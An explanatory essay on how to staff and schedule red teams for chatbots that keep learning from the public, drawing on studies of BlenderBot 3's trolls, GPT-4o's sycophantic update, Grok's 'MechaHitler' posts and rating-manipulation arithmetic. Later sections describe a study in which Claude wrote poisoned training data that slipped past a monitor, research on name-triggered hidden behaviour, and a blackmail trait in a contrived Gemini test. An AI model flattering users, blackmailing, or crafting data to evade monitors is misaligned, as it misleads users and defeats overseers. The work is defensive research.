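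Even identical instructions can favour one team. A former troll can use what they know when asked to start a harassment campaign, but not when asked to look for errors in medical advice. It would help to give both teams one open-ended task and one narrow task, because a difference that appears in both is more likely to come from the testers than from the wording.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise's coverage depends largely on the instructions testers are given. This is reasonable, since testers told to look for physical harm won't report much about privacy. But the experiment measured only success rates, and coverage could even fall if an attacker succeeds more often by repeating the worked examples in its instructions.

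### Who does the work now?

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China, whose average age was 26. Only two were women. Five were in-house red teamers, three were engineers who did red teaming alongside their main job, and one was a product manager. Two worked for outside contractors, five were university researchers, and one was an external expert in risk and crisis management. This group is very different from a panel of people who know particular adversaries.

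Many interviewees had no clear idea of whom they were protecting. When asked, one mentioned people who readily believe others, another mentioned teenagers, and a third named only the customers of the company's shopping platform. One said he tried to take the user's perspective himself. Some companies made the task very narrow. At a large social media platform, four people tested an AI system that writes comments under users' posts. Each had a separate list of keywords to monitor, and their meetings covered only those words.

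A former troll on that team would have little opportunity to contribute. Even if someone noticed that users had begun to mock a victim with a harmless-looking emoji, nobody would be assigned to test it unless it was on a list.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or evaluate the sets of prompts that red teams use. Some treated the work as open exploration and others as sorting outputs into categories, depending largely on their professional background. The researchers conclude that practitioners' ideas of risk lead them to overlook who uses a system, in what setting, and in what kind of conversation.

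Developers often reuse prompt collections written by other teams. If the writers have never seen a harassment campaign, every company that uses their prompts may miss the same failures. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also note that most collections come from institutions in richer countries and rely on English. Running an old collection on a new model many times will not correct either problem.

Automation had not replaced people in the teams that Ren and colleagues studied. Eleven of the interviewees expected a lot from automated tools but did not rely on the available ones because they found them poorly suited to their needs. The interviews predate today's much more capable models, so attitudes may have changed.

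### Why a finding may not lead to a fix

Managers and red teams can judge the same output differently. The red team testing the weather-prediction product made it produce false reports of weather disasters, with some entertaining touches, before the product's managers halted the attacks. One of the contractors told Ren and colleagues that the managers first thought the reports might attract people to the product through social media. Better judgement of severity is of little use if managers can ignore the person who has it.

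Insiders and community testers may be especially easy to ignore. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies used experts and field workers mainly to collect data and gave them little say in a system's design. Other research they review describes ethics work as a low-status chore and finds that people who raise concerns can put their position at risk. A temporary tester with a past in a troll community has even less standing than a junior employee, so someone on the permanent staff would probably have to argue their case.

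In several of the companies, the same people attacked the system and recommended repairs. One interviewee simulated attacks, analysed the results, wrote the report and sent suggestions to other departments. This can speed up repairs, and the person recommending them understands exactly what went wrong. It could also discourage testers from reporting failures that they don't know how to repair, or that would create a lot of extra work for their own team.

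A red team usually can't tell managers how often a failure is likely to happen. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, argue that red teaming should identify failures in realistic settings, while field tests with ordinary users should establish how common they are. For example, a former troll can show that a chatbot will repeat a coded insult, but how many people will see it depends on how others use the product and what they share.

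Field tests are useful only if a company can act on the results. According to Schwartz and colleagues, many organisations lack the skills to turn user reviews, complaints and other feedback into changes to an AI product. A company without those skills could hire excellent insiders, confirm all their findings in a field test, and still release the system unchanged.

### New ways to recruit outsiders

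Companies have begun to look for more outside help. In July 2026, ten years after Tay, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The alliance consists of gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's tests of particular systems.

Microsoft's gifts come without conditions. Pistorius (2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000 for the work of Emily Tseng, who leads a laboratory on the social side of AI safety. Because the researchers choose their own topics, they may find problems that Microsoft would never have thought to ask about, but they may not test any Microsoft product before its release.

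The network of specialists is closer to a red team with inside knowledge. Microsoft wants people who understand specific types of attack, languages, cultures or technical fields that its own staff may not fully cover. That could include someone who has spent years studying a troll community, but the announcement does not mention former members of hostile groups. It also leaves out how many specialists have joined, how Microsoft will choose them, and what happens if they and the internal team disagree about a failure.

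Microsoft says in the announcement that outside expertise is essential in many cases. This may well be right, but the announcement doesn't compare the failures found with and without outsiders. Microsoft could make this comparison with little extra effort. For each test, its own team could record its findings before the specialists begin, and the specialists could then work with the same version of the system and the same instructions. Microsoft could later publish how many confirmed failures only the specialists found and how many of those it fixed.

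## What changes when a system keeps learning from the public?

A red team's findings describe the system as it was when it was tested. If the system keeps learning after release, users change its behaviour through what they say or do, and can introduce new failures even if the company never changes the code.

Users can change a deployed chatbot in four ways. The company can train the next version on their conversations. It can also use their ratings, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, to reward the kinds of answer that people like. The chatbot can store notes about a user and read them in later conversations. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot Meta released that year that did this. If somebody confirmed that their cat was black, it could store the note "I have a black cat." Finally, the chatbot can retrieve public posts or web pages while preparing an answer,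 so anyone who can publish a post may be able to influence what it says.

| Route | Who gets the changed behaviour | How soon | How the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on conversations | Everyone who uses the next version | Usually weeks or months | Restore an older version |
| Ratings | Everyone who uses the next version | Usually weeks or months | Restore an older version |
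| Stored memory | Usually one user | In the same conversation or the next | Delete the note |
| Retrieved posts | Anyone whose question brings up the post | As soon as the search finds it | Block the source or switch off the search |

Restoring an older version also discards everything useful that the newer one learned. A company might prefer to delete the bad examples and train again, but Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that filtering out training examples with an unwanted behaviour often works surprisingly poorly. They studied three traits of a version of Google's Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. For date confusion and blackmail, they found small sets of prompts where dropping the prompts did not remove the behaviour, but keeping them and having a different AI model write the answers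 did. AI models wrote the answers in this study, so the result may not carry over to conversations with the public.

### Which routes companies use

All four routes are in commercial use. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, September 2026) reported that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as products that collect conversations to improve their responses. Users can generally opt out, but *Données personnelles* (Begeek, 2026) points out that opting out does not erase what they have already shared.

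The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a blog post that cites OpenAI's documentation, reports that OpenAI does not train on conversations from business customers or developers who build on its models unless they agree. A shop that runs its customer service bot on one of these models may therefore face little risk from retraining, though the bot could still store memories or search the web.

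Most services have a separate setting for memory, as Begeek notes, so someone who has opted out of training may still be changing what the chatbot tells them. Web search is now a standard feature. The clearest evidence on ratings is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

"Improving responses" can mean training the model directly on a conversation, training a separate filter, or something else, and companies rarely explain which they do. The more detailed accounts describe training in batches. BlenderBot 3's developers called it a continual learner, but they planned to retrain it on large collections of conversations and did not update it while people were talking to it. OpenAI released five major updates to one ChatGPT model in about a year and tested each before release. Training in batches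 gives the company time to inspect the data and the new version. Retrieval does not allow that time, and Tay's developers would not have had it either if the bot really did learn within hours.

### A thousand accounts among a hundred thousand

Suppose 100,000 accounts use a chatbot in a month. 99,000 of them send ten messages each, and the other 1,000, run by people who want to change the bot, send 200 each. Those 1,000 accounts are 1 percent of the total but send about 17 percent of the messages. If the company trains on no more than ten messages from each account, their share of the training messages falls to 1 percent.

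The group could get around this cap by opening more accounts. With 20,000 accounts sending ten messages each, it would again write 17 percent of the data. A former member might estimate better than an engineer how many accounts a group could open and how long its members would keep sending messages.

Letting users opt out makes the problem slightly worse, because people who want to influence a chatbot have no reason to opt out. If 30 percent of ordinary users opted out and nobody in the group did, the group's share without a cap would rise from 17 to 22 percent.

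A group can dominate ratings more easily than conversations because most people rarely rate replies. BlenderBot 3's users rated four or five of every 100 replies. If the ordinary users in the example rated 4 percent of the replies they received and the group rated all of its own, the group would supply 83 percent of all ratings. Even with the cap of ten messages per account, it would supply 20 percent.

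A group can also concentrate on one subject. If one in 1,000 ordinary messages mentions a certain politician, ordinary users write 990 messages about her. A group that writes only about her would supply 91 percent of the data on her with the cap and more than 99 percent without it. With the cap, the company would see only that the group wrote 1 percent of all its data, so it also needs to check shares by topic.

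### BlenderBot 3 and the trolls

Meta released BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, partly to study how a chatbot could learn from the public. Users had to agree not to provoke it into making offensive statements. Within days, Fortune (2022) described screenshots in which the bot repeated stereotypes about Jews and gave conflicting opinions of Donald Trump.

Meta had not yet retrained the bot on any of these conversations, so visitors could not have taught it the stereotypes that way. The stereotypes could have come from its original training, web pages it had retrieved, or something the user had just typed, so a team that blamed retraining would have missed the cause.

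Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported feedback on 260,000 replies, of which users had flagged 0.11 percent as inappropriate. This probably understates the problem. Crowdworkers who later judged a sample of replies for Xu, Ju and colleagues' *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) considered 1.1 percent inappropriate, about ten times the share that users had flagged. The flags also included false positives, since the crowdworkers thought 46 percent of the replies flagged as inappropriate were good.

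About 30 percent of participants had adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. The researchers put a conversation in this group if a safety filter had flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, a definition they admit is rough. The bot's replies were inappropriate 2.4 percent of the time in those conversations, compared with 0.6 percent in the others. Some users were therefore hostile, but nothing in Meta's accounts suggests that they were organised.

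Meta had prepared for trolls. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a small program to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. The program misclassified 4 percent of new messages when all the users were honest, and 31 percent when half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time.

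The researchers then tried to filter out the trolls' data. Discarding individual messages with suspicious labels reduced errors to 19 percent. Discarding all the data from suspicious users reduced them only to 23 percent, because even trolls labelled some messages correctly. The best method combined the two by dropping the worst users entirely and checking the remaining users' messages one by one, which reduced errors to 12 percent. If the researchers had known exactly who the trolls were, errors would have fallen to 8 percent.

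None of these methods reduced errors against what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who send only subtly unsafe messages and always label them safe. The error rate was 21 percent with no filtering and rose to 28 percent with the combined method. The researchers think this kind of troll is realistic.

The trolls in this experiment were simulated, using behaviour that researchers had imagined. Real trolls might mix subtle insults with weeks of helpful feedback, or spread bad messages over many accounts so that none looks suspicious. Ju and colleagues expect trolls to behave differently from one chatbot to another. People who know a hostile group could help by telling the engineers which patterns to simulate before the company relies on a filter.

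The choice of retraining data mattered a great deal. Xu and colleagues compared several methods on a small version of the bot, using an automatic estimate of the share of replies that people would consider good. Before retraining, the score was 83 percent. Adding everything users had typed lowered it to 79 percent. Adding the bot's own replies raised it to only 84 percent, and learning directly from users' ratings gave 85 percent. The researchers got much better results by first training a separate program to judge replies, using users' ratings, crowdworkers' judgements and existing safety data. When that program labelled the replies as good or bad, the score rose to 90 percent, and a second round raised it to over 94 percent. The same program produced the scores, which could have inflated this method's results, but human judges confirmed an improvement in the full-sized bot, from 85 to 94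 percent good replies.

This training improved the small bot's replies on average, but in the most hostile conversations its share of safe replies fell from 64 percent to 60 percent after the first round. A company that watched only the average would have missed that drop. The share rose above 99 percent only when the researchers added examples of how to decline a sensitive subject.

### What OpenAI's testers noticed

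Learning from ratings can fail without trolls. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

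The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so millions of sincere ratings can make a model more sycophantic. OpenAI also saw cases in which a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

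Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. If the ratings were misleading, a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial because of that flaw.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's rules for how its models should behave. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had explicitly listed it as something to check. The company gave more weight to favourable numbers than to the testers' vague feeling, and later called this "the wrong call".

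The testers found a symptom, but their finding did not change what the company released. A former troll would probably have added little, because the fault did not depend on an attacker. A premortem might have helped. If someone had asked staff to imagine that OpenAI had just withdrawn the update and explain why, a colleague who knew about the earlier discussions might well have named sycophancy. That would have given managers something specific to test, though they might still have put more weight on the favourable numbers.

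OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. It removed the behaviour from ChatGPT but could not reverse anything people had done on the model's advice. The company promised to let unquantified concerns block a release in future, and to consider an extra trial for volunteers.

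### Grok and the posts on X

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X on 8 July 2025. In a statement reproduced in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the language model. The company said that for 16 hours, old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

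This failure involved retrieved text and bad instructions. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes one of the instructions xAI blamed, which told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that an outdated instruction led the bot to copy the tone and context of posts on X. On this account, Grok learned nothing lasting from the posts, and xAI could fix the fault by deleting the old code.

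Musk wrote in a post quoted by Maginative that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem by changing the instructions, but "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model. If he is right, the original training also contributed, although xAI had said the faulty update was independent of the model. Outsiders cannot tell how much each cause mattered.

xAI did not blame a coordinated attack. Extremists had written some of the posts that Grok copied, but they need not have known that a chatbot would read them. Someone familiar with these communities could have warned xAI what a bot would sound like if it took its tone from them. An engineer could have found the same fault by giving the updated bot a few extremist posts to answer, provided that the test included the code around the model. A test of the language model alone would have missed it.

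### Training data that passes inspection

Companies that retrain on conversations usually screen them first. In October 2026, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues) tested how well such screening withstands a determined opponent. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave, while passing a monitor similar to one Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role play.

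Claude could practise against the monitor, which an ordinary troll cannot do, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. Still, the result means a company cannot treat a batch of conversations as harmless just because it passed screening, and also has to test the trained model.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of bad examples, so companies can't assume that a few bad examples will disappear among millions of good ones. In one harmless demonstration, the researchers trained a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model, which had been told to answer in German. Every request for a list included the name Michael. The trained model never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, written by a copy that had not been told to use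 German, in response to requests without the name. With this larger dataset, the trained model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provided a contrast. When every example contains both the task and the name, little in the training ties the German to the name rather than the task. Clean examples show the same task without the German, so the model links the German to the name. The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. A model's rate of misaligned answers under one particular instruction rose from about 7 to 16 percent after the researchers mixed in clean data.

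The experiments used small models and specially built datasets, and they did not test the attack through public conversations. People who talk to a commercial chatbot usually write the questions but not the answers, so they would have less control over the training data than the researchers had. Still, the finding undermines the natural test of training a trial model on a suspicious batch alone. Even if that model shows no harm, adding the same batch to the rest of the company's training data could produce a harmful one.

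A red team will also miss hidden behaviour of this kind unless somebody thinks of the name or phrase that triggers it. A person who knows the group behind an attack might guess the phrase if it is one of the group's own jokes or slogans.

### How test results grow old

Even without an attack, each update can remove some failures and create others. Imagine a chatbot with 100 failure modes, of which a red team has found 60. Every week an update replaces 5 percent of them at random, and nobody tests again. After n weeks, coverage is

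60% × 0.95^n.

After four weeks it has fallen to 49 percent, and after twelve to about 32 percent. By then, 46 of the 100 failures are ones that arose after the team did its work.

The 5 percent is an illustration, and the formula assumes that the total stays the same and that known and unknown failures are equally likely to disappear. Coverage can fall even if no old failure goes away. If each update added five new failures, there would be 160 after twelve weeks, and the 60 the team had found would be 38 percent of the total.

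BlenderBot 3's safety filter is a small example of an update that helped in one area and hurt in another. Xu and colleagues retrained the filter on messages from the public. Its score for detecting unsafe messages in that material rose from 51 to 98, where 100 is perfect. The 51 understates the old filter's ability, because that filter was running during collection and the unsafe replies collected were ones it had missed. The score hardly changed on three older test sets, but it fell from 86 to 79 on a fourth, which contained messages crowdworkers had written to fool such filters. A company relying on its old test results would have overestimated how well the retrained filter caught those messages.

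Weekly updates would be much more frequent than OpenAI's five major updates in a year. But a chatbot's behaviour can also change between updates, as it stores more memories about its users and people publish new posts that it can find. The version number doesn't change between updates, so a company can't use it to work out which test results are out of date.

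## How should a red team for such a system be chosen?

No published study appears to have tested a complete procedure for choosing a red team for a continually learning system. The table sets out one possible procedure and marks which steps are based on evidence and which on judgement.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Map the ways users can change the system and the groups with a motive to do so | Judgement, though the clinic workshops show what a narrow map can hide |
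| 2. Run a premortem with one group and a different exercise with another | Some evidence: separate groups list different risks, and premortem teams did better in the torpedo experiment |
| 3. Search incident records for similar cases | Weak evidence, from ratings of relevance |
| 4. Write down what a tester must know to try each scenario | Judgement |
| 5. Choose the mix of testers | Sound arithmetic with guessed inputs |
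| 6. Recruit and vet them | Some evidence for using insiders, from burglary and gang research; the vetting rules are judgement |
| 7. Give separate panels the same instructions and compare their findings | Evidence from statistics and from an experiment with AI attackers |
| 8. Test again after updates and when a new hostile group appears | Evidence that updates can create failures; the timing is judgement |

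### From a map to a list of scenarios

A company should identify the risks it is worried about before it decides whom to hire. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, recommend starting each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The answer to "posed by whom" largely determines whether the company needs testers with inside knowledge of adversaries.

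The map can be a grid, with the routes of influence (retraining, ratings, memory and retrieved posts) along one side and groups of people along the other. Trolls who want a funny screenshot will probably target retrieved posts, because they can see the result the same day. Campaigners who want the chatbot to favour a politician might spend months rating its answers, and scammers might publish web pages that recommend a fake shop. The grid also needs a row for ordinary users, because their sincere ratings helped to make ChatGPT sycophantic.

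The red team should also cover the software around the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI. It also reports that none of 99 papers on AI red teaming described a planning stage before the test, though some of the teams may have planned without writing about it.

One group then does a premortem. A second group, which has not seen the first group's list, goes through the grid and asks what could go wrong in each cell. Both groups should include somebody who knows the likely attackers, because a premortem mainly brings out what its participants already know.

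Incident records can supply scenarios that neither group thought of. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that uses a product's description to find past AI incidents that might be relevant to it. The collection has 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. GPT-4o describes each product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology, the industry and the intended users. The tool gives each matching feature a weight, adds a score for how similar the two descriptions are, and shows the five incidents with the highest totals. For an email marketing product, it returned a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler tool that compared only the descriptions returned one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a user.

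GPT-4o preferred the incidents the full tool chose in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86 percent. The figure was 85 percent for 150 products from the following 20 months, so the method also works on newer products. But GPT-4o had also rated the 50,000 examples used to set the tool's weights, which may have biased its judgments in the tool's favor. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 percent of them. Nobody checked whether the chosen incidents resembled failures that the products later had. In a trial without a control group, 21 people rated their risk plans higher after using RiskLens, but they might have rated any second attempt higher.

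A company that worries about crowds should not rely on the ranking alone. Tang and colleagues added 13 new features to the tool, including how failures spread, which one participant had asked to see. After retraining, whether an incident spread virally or stayed contained had a weight of 0.006, compared with 0.839 for where the product runs. Viral spread, which made Tay's failure so damaging, therefore has almost no effect on the ranking. The company can search by hand for cases in which a crowd changed what a bot wrote, such as the 2014 chatbot game that went wrong on Reddit.

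For each scenario on the combined list, the company then writes down what a tester would have to know.

| Scenario | Knowledge needed | Who could test it |
|---|---|---|
| A command makes the chatbot repeat any text | How to explore a product's features | Generic tester |
| The chatbot repeats a message board's coded insult | The board's current slang | Insider |
| Hundreds of accounts reward answers that favour a conspiracy theory | How the group recruits, and how long its members persist | Insider and engineer |
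| Ordinary users reward flattery | How the model ought to behave | Experienced model designer |

The list will often reveal gaps. Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of languages, cultures, history, law and ethics. The list should also differ from one product to the next. OpenAI prioritized natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for its image generator DALL-E 3.

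### How many of ten testers should be insiders?

Suppose a company can afford ten testers, and its chatbot has 60 general failures and 30 that depend on knowledge of one subculture. Each generic tester has a 10 percent chance of finding any given general failure and a 1 percent chance of finding any given subculture failure. Each insider has a 5 percent chance of finding a given general failure and a 10 percent chance of finding a given subculture failure. These numbers are invented.

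If the testers work independently, the detection formula gives the number of failures that at least one of them finds. With five testers of each kind, the probability that all ten miss a given specific failure is 0.99^5 × 0.90^5, or about 0.56. The team therefore finds about 13 of the 30 specific failures, or 44 percent. The last column shows the totals for a second chatbot, which has 90 general failures and 10 specific ones.

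| Team | General (of 60) | Specific (of 30) | Total, first chatbot | Total, second chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten generic testers | 39 | 3 | 42 | 60 |
| Nine generic, one insider | 38 | 5 | 43 | 59 |
| Five of each | 33 | 13 | 46 | 53 |
| Ten insiders | 24 | 20 | 44 | 43 |

The even mix does best on the first chatbot, but any team with three to eight insiders finds 45 or 46 failures, so the exact number of insiders hardly matters within that range. On the second chatbot, each replacement of a generic tester with an insider lowers the number of failures found.

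The best choice of team can depend on how severe each kind of failure is. On the second chatbot, the even mix finds about ten fewer general failures than the generic team and about three more specific ones. The even mix is therefore better than the generic team if a specific failure is more than about 2.8 times as severe as a general one. If specific failures are five times as severe, severity-weighted coverage is 51 percent for the even mix, 49 percent for ten insiders and 45 percent for ten generic testers.

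Weights can also favour generic testers. If the first chatbot's general failures include dangerous medical advice and its specific ones are mostly rude jokes, the company might count each general failure three times. The generic team's weighted coverage would then be 57 percent, compared with 53 percent for the even mix.

Insiders will probably cost more than generic testers, because the company also has to pay for vetting and support. After nine generic testers have searched the first chatbot, a tenth would find another 2.6 failures on average, while an insider would find 3.9. If all failures count equally, the first insider is worth about one and a half times the price of a generic tester. If specific failures are three times as severe as other failures, the insider is worth about three times the price.

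These results depend heavily on how much better insiders are at finding specific failures, and the example assumes that they are ten times as likely to find one. In the virtual street, burglars were only about 2.4 times as likely as non-offenders to find the hidden jewellery. With that ratio, the even mix would find 37 failures on the first chatbot, fewer than the generic team's 42. For slang the ratio could be far higher than ten, since an outsider may have no chance of recognising a coded insult. A company can roughly estimate the ratio by having two testers of each kind spend a day on an older version whose failures it already knows.

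### Where to find people who know the adversary

The company can look for four kinds of people. The ratings in this table are judgements, since no study has compared all four.

| Source | Freshness | Trust | Cost | Access to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current members | Know this week's jokes and tricks | Low: may leak findings or save the best trick for themselves | Low fees, close supervision | Private chats and plans |
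| Former members | Declines after they leave | Depends on why they left and whom they still know | Vetting and support | Memories of private channels, perhaps a few contacts |
| Researchers | Good if they are still collecting data | High: they have a reputation to lose | Professional fees | Mostly public posts, but from many groups |
| Moderators | Good for whatever reaches the platform | High, especially for permanent staff | Low if the company already employs them | Deleted posts as well as published ones, but little of the planning |

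Anthropic has taken the research route. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists experts in terrorism, radicalization and child safety among the outsiders who help it test its policies and models, and its *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* names the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism as a partner on radicalization. The 2025 account gives one example of a result, from tests with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. The tests looked at when Claude might give outdated information about the 2024 US election, and Anthropic then added a banner pointing users to better sources. That problem was outdated facts, so the example is little evidence about the value of knowing an adversary.

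For most companies, researchers and moderators are a sensible first choice because they are easier to trust. Moderators are especially useful for recognizing slang and repeated tricks. Former members are worth the extra trouble when a scenario depends on how a group plans, recruits or reacts to being blocked. Hiring current members is hard to justify because a company can learn some of what they know by watching public channels. Anthropic already monitors social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums where bad actors might operate.

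The Chinese company that placed aggressive users among its professional testers came close to hiring current adversaries, but Ren and colleagues don't report how many problems those users found that the professionals had missed.

### Vetting, secrecy and legal protection

A short work test checks an insider's knowledge better than a banned account or a good story does. The company could collect 20 posts, half from the group and half by outsiders imitating it, and ask each candidate to identify the real ones and explain the jokes. Someone from a different part of the group's network should mark the answers. The company should also ask former members when and why they left, and whether they still have friends or enemies there. Nobody has tested these checks on red teamers.

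Secrecy matters because a test can reveal an unknown way around a model's safeguards, which Ahmad and colleagues warn can help attackers if it leaks. A company can give each tester a separate account, record every session, and keep real users' data out of the test system. It can also avoid telling insiders what the other panel has found, which limits leaks and keeps the comparison between panels fair.

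Limiting what testers see makes it harder for them to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers details of its safeguards, known vulnerabilities and live scores from its filters, which helped them target promising areas rather than search blindly. A company would be rash to give all this to someone who recently left a hostile forum. It could instead pair that insider with an engineer. The insider would see the product as users will, along with a full list of its features, and suggest what the forum's members would try. The engineer, who can see the filters' scores, would then try variations of those suggestions.

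The test copy must also be able to store memories, retrieve new posts and retrain on the testers' conversations, or testers will miss the failures that make this kind of system different. It must be separate from the public version, or the testers' attacks could end up in the public version's training data. The test also has to last long enough to include retraining. Feffer and colleagues found exercises that ran from 30 minutes to two weeks, and even two weeks may be too short for one round. The company could schedule a second session after the copy has trained on what testers typed in the first.

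Outside testers need written permission, because a company's general security policy may not protect them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers flaws in its computer systems but excludes red teaming of its models. Its programme on the bug-reporting site HackerOne also excludes jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and harmful content. Anthropic provides an email address for reporting these, and generally presumes that researchers who follow its guidelines are acting in good faith.

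Sinha and colleagues recommend the formal rules of engagement that cybersecurity teams use. For a chatbot, these should state which systems testers may attack, when and how they may do so, and whom to call if something goes wrong. The company can promise not to sue, but it can't authorise anyone to break criminal law. This limit matters particularly to a former extremist, whose saved prompts could look like a return to old activities. A signed copy of the rules and a session log would help to explain the prompts.

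### Pay and psychological harm

Feffer and colleagues found that incentives for human testers ranged from fixed payments and prizes to appeals to contribute to AI safety. Paying for each harmful output encourages testers to repeat one trick, so an hourly rate is safer. A bonus for failures that nobody else has reported would encourage variety, but it could tempt insiders to hold back a good trick until the bonus rises.

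In the South Korean study of people targeted by a stereotype, Kim and colleagues paid each participant $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, including 45 minutes of red teaming. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay, so a distressed tester would not lose money by doing so.

Participants' distress rose sharply even though the task was short (a standardised difference of about 1.08), and the researchers recommended further support for five of the 20 because of their reactions. One participant described a pounding heartbeat, and others felt shame or thought their future might not turn out well. Participants' self-esteem did not change significantly, but they became more conscious of the stigma against their group. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time for the task. Kim and colleagues had no comparison group and did not follow participants up, so the study can't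 show whether outsiders would have felt the same or how long the distress lasted.

The researchers had already turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. A company should do the same, even though this may exclude some of the people who know the harm best.

Former members of a hostile group face a different danger, because the work involves acting like the people they used to be. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes actors who began to confuse their characters' thoughts with their own, and content moderators who adopted fringe views after repeated exposure. Knowing that the other party is artificial may offer little protection. In a virtual version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people give electric shocks to a learner, participants showed physical signs of stress even when the learner communicated only by text. Nobody has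 studied whether red teaming draws former extremists back, so a cautious company would not hire anyone who left such a group recently.

Pendse and colleagues borrow several remedies from actors and therapists. Testers can use a separate computer profile when playing the attacker, talk with colleagues afterwards about how the role felt, and switch between different kinds of task. Secrecy agreements should let them discuss their feelings with testers elsewhere. No trial has shown that these remedies work for red teamers.

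*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds content warnings, breaks and a choice of topics. For *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), researchers worked with 15 people who design crowdsourced tasks, 11 workers and three platform representatives on how specific a warning should be and how far workers can act on it. Even a clear warning is of little use to someone who needs the fee and can't choose another task. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of content moderators, suggests that repeated exposure, pressure from the organisation and poor support could together harm red teamers. Counselling would address only part of the problem if a company kept impossible quotas.

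### When to test again

Several events should trigger a new test:

- The company changes the model, its instructions, its filters or the code that retrieves posts.
- The chatbot gains a new route of influence, such as memory, or becomes available in a new language.
- New accounts start to supply an unusual share of the ratings or conversations on one topic.
- A hostile group starts to discuss the product, or moderators meet slang they don't recognise.
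- Users report a failure that no scenario covered.
- A fixed period passes without any of these events.

The company does not need the whole team each time it tests the product. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI used red teamers' prompts as the starting point for automated tests of DALL-E 3, which it could repeat quickly and cheaply. A company can run saved tests after every update to see whether known failures have returned. Saved tests won't reveal a new kind of failure, so one insider and one generic tester could also explore the product every month, and the full team could return after major changes.

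This means saving some testers for after launch. Suppose the company has ten testers, half of them insiders, test the first chatbot before launch. They find 51 percent of its failures. If updates replace 5 percent of the failure modes each week, coverage falls to about 27 percent after 12 weeks. If the company instead uses six testers before launch and four in week 12, with insiders making up half of each group, coverage is only 35 percent at launch but reaches 39 percent after the second test. Saving testers for later makes sense for a quiet launch. A company that expects a crowd on the first day, as Microsoft should have with Tay, might still want all ten at the start.

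### Would the money do more elsewhere?

Adding testers brings diminishing returns. On the first chatbot, an even mix of ten testers finds 46 of the 90 failures, 20 find 68 and 30 find 79. Even with 30 testers, the company would release the product with 11 undiscovered failures. Other defences can reduce the harm from failures that no tester knows about.

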